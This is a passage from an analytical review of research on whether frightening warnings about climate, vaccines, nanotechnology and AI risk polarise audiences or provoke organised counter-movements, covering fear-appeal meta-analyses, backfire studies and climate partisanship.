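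The average effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), where d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is modest but in the direction campaigners want.

The researchers also looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfired, and found none. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* explains a popular theory called the extended parallel process model, which holds that frightened people either deal with the danger by following the advice or deal with their fear, for instance through reactance. The smaller benefit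 is inconsistent with a strong version of this theory, which predicts that frightening people without telling them what they can do will drive them away.

Making a message even more frightening also seems to have done no harm. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so the true effect of the extra fear could easily have been slightly good or slightly bad. The worst result for any type of message was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. This was also well within the range that chance could produce.

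These results may not fully apply to an alarm campaign about a technology. Only 13 of the samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.45). Most of the rest were about health or safety, where people can usually protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated or wearing a seat belt. A person worried about reactors or advanced AI can do little except support a policy and hope that others do too. Many of the audiences were also university students, whose average views may be a poor guide to how a wider public would divide.

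The analysis provides even less evidence about the messenger, because few of the original experiments described the source in enough detail for Tannenbaum and colleagues to test its effect. They also did not compare commands with gentler wording, which would have been the most direct test of reactance. An average for a whole sample can also hide a minority who moved in the opposite direction. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of vaccine messages, notes that defensive reactions may be most common among the people at greatest risk.

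One of the better-known examples of a frightening message going wrong comes from vaccination. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed American parents pictures of children with diseases that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine prevents. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, the pictures increased belief in the false claim that the vaccine causes autism. This looks like a backfire, though on a belief the pictures did not address. Perhaps the pictures made parents think of sick children in general, including those they had heard were harmed by vaccines.

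The wider research on vaccines is more favourable to fear appeals. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that they generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people were vaccinated, and it found that those who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to have the injection than those who saw an ordinary one. If messages can easily shift attitudes without changing behaviour, a hostile reaction in a survey may also not lead to action.

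### Dire messages about the climate

People who say alarm backfires often cite two experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, published in 2011 as *Apocalypse Soon?*. Feinberg and Willer proposed that many people believe the world is just, orderly and stable. In their account, a message about innocent people suffering from severe climate change threatens that belief, and people can protect it by doubting the message.

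In the first experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read one of two versions of a news article about global warming. Both began with the same facts, but one ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other with possible solutions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, students who read the apocalyptic version became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they had agreed with statements expressing belief in a just world, such as "people get what they deserve". Those who read about solutions became more open to believing in global warming. The apocalyptic ending was both more frightening and less hopeful, so hopelessness may have caused the scepticism. The experiment also provided little data on students who believed strongly in a just world. If they made up half the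 sample, only about 24 of them would have read each version.

The second experiment used 45 volunteers recruited online. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, which were meant to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the rest unscrambled sentences about justice failing. All of them then watched a video in which global warming put children in danger. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the volunteers given the sentences about justice prevailing were more sceptical about global warming afterwards and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. Everyone saw the same alarming video, so the experiment could test who was most likely to resist an alarming message but not whether a calmer one would have worked better.

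Feinberg and Willer later questioned their own results. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), they and two other researchers described the original studies as underpowered, meaning too small to give reliable results. They proposed replications with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments combined. Public opinion on climate change had also shifted since 2011, so even a reliable result from that year might no longer have held.

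A much bigger experiment tested eleven kinds of climate message on nearly 60,000 people in 63 countries. Messages about dire consequences increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12% (*The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences*, Anthropocene Magazine, 2024). But they reduced support for climate policy among sceptics, and across the whole sample they reduced tree-planting, which participants could bring about by doing a tedious task. The result for sceptics is what one would expect if dire messages threatened their worldview. It also suggests how a campaign can misjudge its own success, because the people sharing its material may not notice its effect on sceptics.

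Warnings about human extinction might threaten people's beliefs even more directly. In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues ran five studies of how people who believe in an immortal soul react to predictions of the end of humanity. In two of them, believers were less resistant than non-believers to an article making such a prediction. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality, such as being remembered after death, made believers resist the evidence more. A campaigner would find it hard to predict which reaction an extinction warning would get.

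People's beliefs about what would cause a catastrophe may affect their response as much as their fear of it. In survey research described by the UCI School of Social Ecology, people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action. Those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. The survey did not test any messages, but its findings suggest why two equally frightened people could disagree about regulation.

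### The backfire effect

When Feinberg and Willer's work appeared, researchers were already worried that facts could strengthen false beliefs. In the first experiment in *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) gave 130 American students a mock news article that quoted President George W. Bush in a way that suggested Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some students also read a correction saying that inspectors had found no such weapons. Among conservatives, almost two-thirds of those who read the correction believed Iraq had possessed the weapons, compared with about a third of those who did not read it. This became known as the backfire effect, in which a message moves its audience away from the position it argues for.

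Even in the original article, the backfire effect was unreliable. In a second experiment, with 197 students, a correction about Iraq no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, although one about tax cuts did. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose the kinds of political questions on which backfire seemed most likely, but could reproduce the effect only with one version of the question about Iraq's weapons, and it disappeared when they simplified the wording. On most issues, the corrections made people of all political views more accurate.

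Nyhan and Reifler accepted much of this, and later found with Wood and Porter that correcting a false statement by Donald Trump made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without making them like him any less. People can therefore accept a fact without changing their political loyalties, so someone can believe a warning and still oppose the people giving it.

These studies test the backlash claim only indirectly, because they look at correcting false beliefs rather than warning of a danger. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested it more directly in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), which used three large experiments to study responses to evidence and arguments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Even people who strongly disagreed with the material tended to move slightly towards it. Unwelcome information alone is probably not enough for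 a warning to make people more hostile on average.

### Nanotechnology

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) found a stronger sign of polarisation in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, a study of more than 1,800 Americans. Most of them had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few billionths of a metre, so few could already have had an opinion to defend. People are in a similar position when a campaign begins to warn about a new technology.

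Half the sample read only a bare description. The others also read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. The researchers compared two groups with opposite cultural values: hierarchical individualists, who respect traditional authority and dislike interference with markets, and egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and collective responsibility. Among people who read only the description, about 61% of each group thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Among those who also read the two paragraphs, 86% of hierarchical individualists thought so, compared with 23% of egalitarian communitarians.

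A 63-point gap opened between egalitarians and individualists within a few minutes, without any party telling its supporters what to think. This supports the idea that people judge an unfamiliar danger by their existing values. The egalitarians became much more worried, as a campaigner would hope, but worry among the individualists fell by 25 points. Everyone in the second group read about both benefits and risks, so it is unclear whether the individualists were rejecting the warning or just welcoming the benefits. A third group that read only about the risks would have helped to settle this.

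Nanotechnology was later used in sunscreens, clothing and electronics without becoming a major political dispute in America. GM food, which did face a long alarm campaign, had no party gap either. People can evidently divide by values over an unfamiliar risk, but outside a laboratory something else usually has to happen first.

### Disruptive protest

A campaign also communicates through its tactics, and many people see nothing of it except a blocked road. For *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on reactions to such tactics. Participants learned about protests by movements for animal rights, against abortion or against Trump, among others, and the researchers varied how extreme the protests were. The most extreme versions harmed others, caused serious disruption, or both.

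More extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and support for its central cause in five. People saw the actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and stopped seeing them as people like themselves. The effect was largely the same whatever people's politics or previous views on the issue. This is evidence that the main explanation is dislike of the messenger rather than worldview threat, though here the dislike usually spread to the cause.

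The dilemma in the title is that extreme protests also attract attention. A polite demonstration may make everyone who hears of it slightly more sympathetic, but most people will never hear of it. The experiments remove this difference in attention because every participant reads about the protest. They can show what people think of a road blockade once they know about it, but not whether a movement would be better off if nobody had heard of it.

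Disruption can also affect groups that took no part in it. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's most confrontational groups on support for its moderate groups. The confrontational groups might embarrass the whole movement or make the moderates look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, with two experiments on a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and changed only what another group in the movement was doing.

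Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had radical aims. Compared with a group using radical tactics, the moderate group seemed less radical than it did on its own, and participants identified with it more. Disruption can therefore lower support for one organisation while raising it for another in the same movement, because people dislike the group that blocks a road and judge the group with a petition by comparison. The moderates benefit only if the public has heard of them and can tell the two groups apart.

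In November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and stopped traffic for several days. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Support for Friends of the Earth, which was not involved in the protest, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did not change.

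The effect on Friends of the Earth was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to the protest. The annual UN climate conference took place the same month and may have made environmental groups more visible. But the same survey found no serious backlash against climate policy, which it should have detected if there had been one.

Germans seem to have come to dislike climate activists more without worrying less about the climate. According to the research group More in Common, the share of Germans who supported the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in 2023, a period in which members of the group Letzte Generation glued themselves to roads. Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) compared Germans who happened to answer a survey just before a climate protest with those who answered just after one. They found that concern about climate change was about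 one percentage point higher after the protests, and saw no sign that it fell in any group they examined. American opinion on nuclear power had changed in a similar way after Three Mile Island, when the anti-nuclear movement probably gained critics as well as sympathisers.

Surveys that ask people directly about protesters find more negative reactions. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans in 2022 about tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging art, 46% said these reduced their support for action on climate change and 13% said they increased it. But, as with polls that asked whether Fukushima had changed people's minds, respondents may only have been restating views they already held.

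Campaigners against AI use both kinds of tactics. PauseAI mostly holds lawful demonstrations, while police have arrested members of Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. If the earlier results apply, Stop AI's blockades should reduce its support and might help PauseAI. But the names are so similar that many people may not realise the groups are separate.

### Warnings about AI

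The largest experiments on AI warnings tested a different complaint, made by some critics, that stories about human extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, run between February and June 2024. Two were in the US and one was split between the US and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

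Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was harder to detect after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The warnings therefore had a small effect in the intended direction. Participants still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe.

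The results on distraction were more mixed than the article's title suggests. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines reduced the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third, larger experiment did not replicate this reduction. Expected impact instead rose by 0.11 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The headlines also led people to see AI as more capable of causing immediate harms in the first experiment, but only weakly in the third. On balance, the evidence is against a large distraction effect.

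These experiments can't show whether warnings about AI polarise people. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, but they report the effects for all participants together. The rise of about a quarter of a point could have been the same across the political spectrum, or half a point on one side and nothing on the other.

AI specialists may be harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, and randomly assigned each one of four readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last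 part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the study could reliably have detected only a large effect in either direction.

Some of the specialists were plainly irritated. One called a reading "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph. These comments are consistent with dislike of the messenger or the style, but they don't amount to a backfire unless the specialists also became less concerned. The least concerned specialists tended to know the fewest terms from AI safety research. Field takes this as a sign that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism, though people who think a subject is pointless have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

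A live event in March 2026 seems to have had a larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for stopping the race to build superintelligent AI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

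Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

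| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% in the last row is two people out of ten, so it could easily be due to chance and is weak evidence that experts react against alarming messages. Attendees also rated their own familiarity only after the event, when those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more willing to claim expertise.

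The sample was unusual because everyone in it had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about human extinction, and 93% already agreed beforehand that preventing it should be a global priority. There was no comparison group that attended a different event, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. A more serious problem for measuring backlash is that 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, but anyone annoyed enough to walk out would also be among them. The study is reasonable evidence that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in about an hour, but it provides very little evidence about how a hostile audience would react.

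### What short experiments miss about organised opposition

A counter-movement needs only a very small share of the population. Suppose a warning makes one adult in a thousand angry enough to join a group defending the technology, and makes everyone else slightly more worried. An experiment that showed the warning to 10,000 people would include about ten potential recruits, and its average result would be an increase in worry. In a country of 250 million adults, the same rate would produce 250,000 recruits. The 3,000 people who rallied for the Seabrook reactor in 1977 were less than half of 1% of New Hampshire's population, too few for most opinion studies to detect.

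Experiments also leave out most of what turns a reaction into an organised movement. Participants read alone, usually hear from only one side, and aren't asked for money afterwards. In a real dispute, opponents reply to the warning, friends discuss it, and politicians may give party cues, which signal to supporters which side their party is on. A small irritation could fade within a day or grow with repetition, and a survey taken five minutes after someone reads a headline can't show which will happen.

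These studies don't measure how warnings affect institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open whether extinction stories change what institutions put on their agendas, which work gets funding and what regulators attend to. The studies don't measure institutional opposition either. A firm decides whether to set up a lobby based on what it expects new rules to cost, and it may set one up even if its executives believe the warning and aren't irritated by it.

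Meyer and Staggenborg argue that counter-movements form when a campaign looks likely to win. If they are right, an experiment in which a message persuades most people could be a sign of more opposition to come, because a persuasive message gives the technology's defenders more reason to organise.

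## How a question of risk becomes a party question

Most warnings about technology never divide Democrats and Republicans. After decades of warnings about GM food, the parties hold almost the same views on it, and they differ moderately on nuclear power. Their gap on climate change is among the largest in American politics, so climate change is the best case for studying how a party gap forms.

Climate change did not start out as a party question. In August 1988, two months after Hansen's testimony, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to meet the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In 1997 Gallup found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 42%. Of the 30 points by which the gap grew, 24 came from Democrats becoming more convinced and 6 from Republicans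 becoming less so. Republican doubts grew quickly over the next two years, but backlash does not describe most of the change up to 2008.

### From scientists to politicians

Most people cannot judge climate science for themselves, so they rely on shortcuts. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how voters take their party's position as a guide, often without checking whether it is accurate. Party cues can also work in reverse, as when someone who distrusts a politician treats her enthusiasm for a cause as a reason to doubt it.

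People have to hear about a risk from politicians before it becomes a party question. With global warming, they mostly didn't in the late 1980s. *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000) reviews research showing that early news stories on the subject relied heavily on scientists. As the stories moved from the science to regulations and treaties, economic and political specialists became the main sources. Nobody had to plan this change, because a reporter covering a treaty will naturally call the people who have to vote on it.

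Politicians took sides slowly, and Republicans did so less consistently than Democrats. Al Gore, President Clinton's vice-president, had made the climate his signature subject. But George W. Bush also campaigned in 2000 on a promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. He dropped the promise as too expensive less than two months after taking office. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, also supported a cap on emissions.

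In the autumn of 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned to persuade Americans that global warming was real, and its opponents argued against it. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed the public before and after the campaign. Opinion in the country as a whole hardly changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans widened because the Democrats moved towards the administration's view and the Republicans did not.

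Advocacy groups then divided along party lines. Environmental organisations endorsed mostly Democrats, while conservative think tanks attacked climate policy, and a Republican who supported it could expect little help from either. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's primary heavily in 2010, though he had annoyed conservative voters on other questions too. Defeats like his leave each party's remaining politicians more uniform in their views, so voters then get clearer cues about where the party stands.

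### The think tanks before Kyoto

Conservative groups had been at work for years by then. McCright and Dunlap searched the websites of leading conservative think tanks for documents about global warming written between 1990 and 1997. They found 278 from 14 organisations, and obtained and read 224 of them.

The documents made three main claims. Seventy-one percent argued that the evidence for global warming was weak or wrong, and 62% argued that policies against it would do more harm than good, nearly always by damaging the economy. Some also argued that a warmer world would be better. Only 14% called global warming a political tool of the Clinton administration, so the think tanks were not mainly presenting it as a Democratic cause.

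The documents' dates are more informative than their claims. The think tanks produced nine in 1992, the year of the Rio "Earth Summit". Dunlap and McCright, in *The Climate Change Denial Campaign*, treat the summit as the moment environmentalism became a powerful global force. Output then fell, and the total for 1990 to 1995 was only 27. It rose to 31 in 1996 and 166 in 1997, as governments prepared to agree binding limits on emissions in Kyoto that December. Books and long policy studies made up 85% of the early documents, but press releases and newspaper opinion pieces were the most common kinds in the last two years.

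The think tanks were busiest when a treaty was close, after press coverage of global warming had peaked in 1989 and early 1990. If they had simply been reacting to the volume of alarm, they should have been busiest at that peak, so the timing better fits Meyer and Staggenborg's condition about threatened interests.

However, some of the increase must come from how the documents were collected. McCright and Dunlap gathered them in 1998 from websites, which hardly existed before the mid-1990s, and a think tank setting up a site had little reason to post old press releases. Their search found nothing from before 1990, although the Marshall Institute had issued its first sceptical report in 1989. The rise from 31 to 166 in a single year is harder to explain this way.

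McCright and Dunlap's second study, *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), examined whether the effort had any influence. It followed five scientists who publicly disputed global warming, four of them fellows at conservative think tanks, and covered 37 congressional hearings with 287 testimonies. Think tank fellows testified three times between 1990 and 1994 and six times between 1995 and 1997. The numbers are tiny, but the increase likely happened because Republicans won Congress in the 1994 elections, and the majority party chairs the committees that choose most of the witnesses.

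McCright and Dunlap consider the conservative movement a major reason why the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but the Senate vote they cite fits that argument poorly. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that it would not accept a treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. One of the two lead sponsors was Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, who had reason to oppose carbon limits without any prompting from think tanks. Polls the following year found that most Americans wanted the treaty ratified. The counter-movement was producing the most material around this time, yet the two parties' supporters barely differed on whether warming had begun.

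### The $900 million

Robert Brulle (2014) examined the tax records of 91 American organisations that had opposed climate action. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010, which is the most quoted number about this counter-movement. About $64 million a year of that came from foundations he could identify, mostly conservative ones. He also found signs that donors were increasingly hiding their identities by giving through funds that don't name the source of their money.

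Brulle's figure measured the groups' income, but the Guardian's headline said that conservative groups were spending up to $1 billion a year to fight action on climate change. Brulle's own university repeated the claim in Drexel News' *Conservative groups spend up to $1bn a year to fight action* (2013). The Capital Research Center, a conservative organisation that disputes his account, pointed out the error. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* correctly reported the figure as the groups' average annual income.

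The difference is large, because most of these organisations also work on tax, health care, defence and much else. Nobody knows what share of the money went on the climate, but a tenth would be $90 million. Total income can be a poor guide to climate activity. In McCright and Dunlap's earlier count, the Heritage Foundation, one of the richest conservative think tanks, had 8 documents on global warming on its website, while the much smaller Heartland Institute had 38. Brulle's figure is better evidence that the opposition had secure institutions behind it than of how much effort it made.

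### Recoiling from Democrats

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that prominent Democrats drove Republicans towards scepticism by taking up the warnings. Merkley and Stecula think these Democrats' messages were the main thing Republican voters were hearing, and that accounts of organised denial miss this.

"Party Cues in the News", by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, annual from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. The study used software to count party cues in news coverage over the same years, along with other possible causes. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with later changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. To test whether the cues caused these changes, the study also included an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans recruited online saw messages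 from party politicians. The results supported the argument that they did.

This is the closest that research on climate opinion comes to direct evidence of backlash, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Fourteen years of quarterly data give at most 56 observations, and much else happened in those years. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of climate speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that politicians' attention to the subject followed news stories and outside events. Democratic cues therefore tend to come when something else might be changing people's minds. This problem is worst in 2009, when Democrats were pushing a major climate bill through the House during a deep recession. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the recession explained most of the fall in public concern.

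An article published by the Breakthrough Institute makes the same case based on the news people saw. It argues that the warnings conservatives encountered came overwhelmingly from politicians with opposing values, and that mainstream conservative outlets carried a more mixed message than the usual story of denial suggests. This seems plausible for the 1990s and early 2000s, but less so for talk radio or for the years after 2009.

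Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, provides some support for the idea that political cues shape opinion. How closely conservatives followed the news was perhaps the best predictor of whether they doubted climate change, but it was unrelated to whether they doubted evolution. He also compared different periods, countries and experimental conditions, and found that opinion on warming depended strongly on how many ideological cues people received. This shows that conservatives were picking up their doubts from political debate, but not whether they were following Republicans or reacting against Democrats, since anyone who watches a lot of political news gets plenty of cues from both.

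### Which of them did most of the work

At least four things may have divided Americans over climate change: the warnings themselves, the politicians who delivered them, the policies attached to them, and organised denial.

The warnings alone look like the weakest explanation for the party divide. By 1997, Americans had heard them for nearly ten years, and the gap between the parties was only 4 points.

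A chapter on secret political money from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office blames denial for the polarisation. It argues that the fossil fuel industry gained control of one party and so created the illusion of a partisan divide, which conservative media then used to rally voters already primed by decades of disinformation. The chapter emphasises Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let corporations spend without limit on elections. But the gap was already 34 points two years before the decision, so the money it released can only have widened or hardened it. Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, also gave a speech on the climate almost every week the Senate was sitting from 2012, and on Merkley and Stecula's theory those speeches would have added to the polarisation.

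The two accounts are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Think tanks could have persuaded Republican politicians without ordinary Republicans hearing of them, and Gore could have put off Republican voters at the same time. Testing the two accounts separately would require a period when Democrats talked a lot about the climate and there was no organised denial, or the reverse, and the United States has not had one.

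Ozone depletion is the closest comparison to global warming. Scientists warned in the 1970s and 1980s that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several of the conservative scientists who later disputed global warming disputed this too. In 1987 Ronald Reagan's government signed a treaty limiting the chemicals, the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0, and no lasting party gap opened. A frightening global warning, a binding treaty and some organised denial are therefore not enough to produce a party gap. Limiting these chemicals cost far less than limiting fossil fuels would have, and the largest manufacturer, DuPont, eventually supported the limits. This suggests that the policy and its cost help explain the party gap over climate, as does Campbell and Kay's experiment with different climate remedies. However, much of the denial about ozone came after the treaty, when it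 was too late to have much effect.

The policy seems to best explain why anyone organised, and the politicians seem to best explain why ordinary voters then divided as they did. Organised denial probably had its greatest effect between those two stages, by giving Republican politicians a respectable reason to oppose measures that many of them already disliked.

### Two vaccines

Two vaccines make a neater comparison, because the viruses they prevent, hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), both spread through sex and cause cancer. American health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. States required it for school, usually with little publicity, and coverage among infants later passed 90%. The HPV vaccine, Gardasil, arrived in 2006 and set off a national argument within months.

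In *Science* in 2013, Dan Kahan attributed the dispute over the vaccine Gardasil to how its maker, Merck, introduced it. Merck first sought fast approval for girls only, then lobbied state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. Parents had learned about hepatitis B vaccination from a paediatrician, but many learned about Gardasil from television reports of politicians arguing over whether the state should compel eleven-year-old girls to be vaccinated against a sexually transmitted infection. Kahan thought that if Merck had waited a few years for approval for both sexes and left decisions about requiring the vaccine to health officials, it would have been no more controversial than the hepatitis B vaccine.

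He had some experimental evidence on how the messenger affects opinion. In a 2010 study of about 1,500 Americans, he and his colleagues presented arguments for and against the HPV vaccine and varied which kind of expert made them. When experts argued the side people expected from their apparent values, participants with opposing values moved further apart. When the experts swapped sides, so that people heard the unwelcome argument from someone who seemed to share their outlook, the division shrank.

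The comparison still has only two cases, and they differ in more than publicity. Babies get the hepatitis B vaccine and can catch the virus from their mothers at birth, so parents need not think about sex. Gardasil was given at the age when parents start to worry about sex. It was also expensive, at roughly $360 for three doses, and it appeared when cable news and the internet had made medical disputes more prominent than in 1991. Parents who turned it down mostly told government surveys that it seemed unnecessary, that they worried about safety, or that no doctor had recommended it, and few mentioned politics.

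The party divide was also less clear than Kahan suggests. In February 2007, Rick Perry of Texas, a Republican, became the first governor to order the vaccine for schoolgirls. His own party led the opposition, and the legislature overturned the order within months. Republicans objected to the compulsion, which suggests that the policy mattered more to them than the party of the politician behind it. Merck seems to have drawn the same conclusion, because it stopped lobbying for mandates in the month Perry issued his order.

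Hepatitis B itself may now provide a better test of Kahan's basic idea than his original comparison did. In September 2025 President Trump said that newborns did not need the vaccine because the disease is sexually transmitted. In December a federal advisory committee, whose members his health secretary had replaced, voted to stop recommending it for every newborn. Only the politics has changed since the years when the vaccine drew little controversy, so a new split between Republican and Democratic parents over the vaccine would support Kahan's idea.

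### When a warning picks up a party label

These cases suggest some conditions that anyone could check against a new issue.

If the messenger matters, the gap between the parties should start to widen after leading politicians from one party take up the warning. Scientists or campaigners with no party should be able to repeat it for years without the same result. Climate opinion in 1997 fits this, and so does opinion on GM food, which neither American party adopted as its issue. A campaign could test the theory by tracking its support among both parties before and after its first prominent political ally speaks. If the gap opened first and the politician then took advantage of it, that would count against the theory.

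**The policy** is easier to test, because researchers can attach different remedies to the same danger and assign them at random, as Campbell and Kay did. The prediction is that a tax, a ban or a mandate will divide people more than research funding or a product standard would. Campaigners may well find that the remedy they think necessary is the divisive one.

It should also matter who stands to lose. When the costs fall on voters and donors of both parties, legislators should side with their region or industry rather than their party, as Byrd did. The issue is likely to become a party question once most of the losers are on one side. Oil and gas companies' political donations have gone increasingly to Republicans since the 1990s, and the coal states that once elected Democrats now elect Republicans, so those who stand to lose from climate policy are much more concentrated in one party than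 they used to be. But cause and effect are hard to separate, since companies give money to politicians who already agree with them. To show that donors influenced the party's position, one would have to show that they moved before the party did.

None of these conditions refers to how frightening the warning is. The climate and vaccine evidence gives little reason to add that as a condition, though leaving it out may be a mistake.

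### Correcting beliefs about the other party

A party label affects how people see each other as well as how they see the issue. Republicans may assume that every Democrat wants the most drastic climate policy, and Democrats may assume that every Republican denies the problem. If such assumptions sustain a division, meeting people who don't fit them might reduce that division.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 American adults. Each person chose a political issue, explained their position, and then had a short conversation about it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the person's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with them. People whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion were the comparison group.

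Before the conversations, people felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them cut that gap by 5.3 points, mainly because people felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to an ally who disagreed with them cut it by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt colder towards their own party. Talking to an opponent who agreed also reduced how far apart people thought the parties were on the issue, by 9.6 points from an average of 49.5.

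An opponent who disagreed as expected reduced the difference in warmth by 3.0 points, almost as much as the surprising ally did. This effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suspect the effect arose partly because they had told the chatbot to stay civil, so politeness may also explain some of the other results.

Participants' own opinions on the issue did not change. When 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. The only one that lasted was that people who had talked to the disagreeing ally still thought their party's views were further from their own than the comparison group did. A few minutes with a chatbot is a weak treatment compared with years of political news, so a longer programme might do better. On this evidence, though, correcting people's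 beliefs about the other side makes them briefly friendlier but does not change their disagreement about the risk.

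## Who organised against AI risk advocacy, and why

AI risk advocacy became a public campaign in 2023, before either American party had claimed the subject, so voters had few party cues to follow. Its first organised opponents were mostly engineers, investors and academics. They agreed on little else, and some wanted more regulation of AI.

### From the pause letter to the bestseller list

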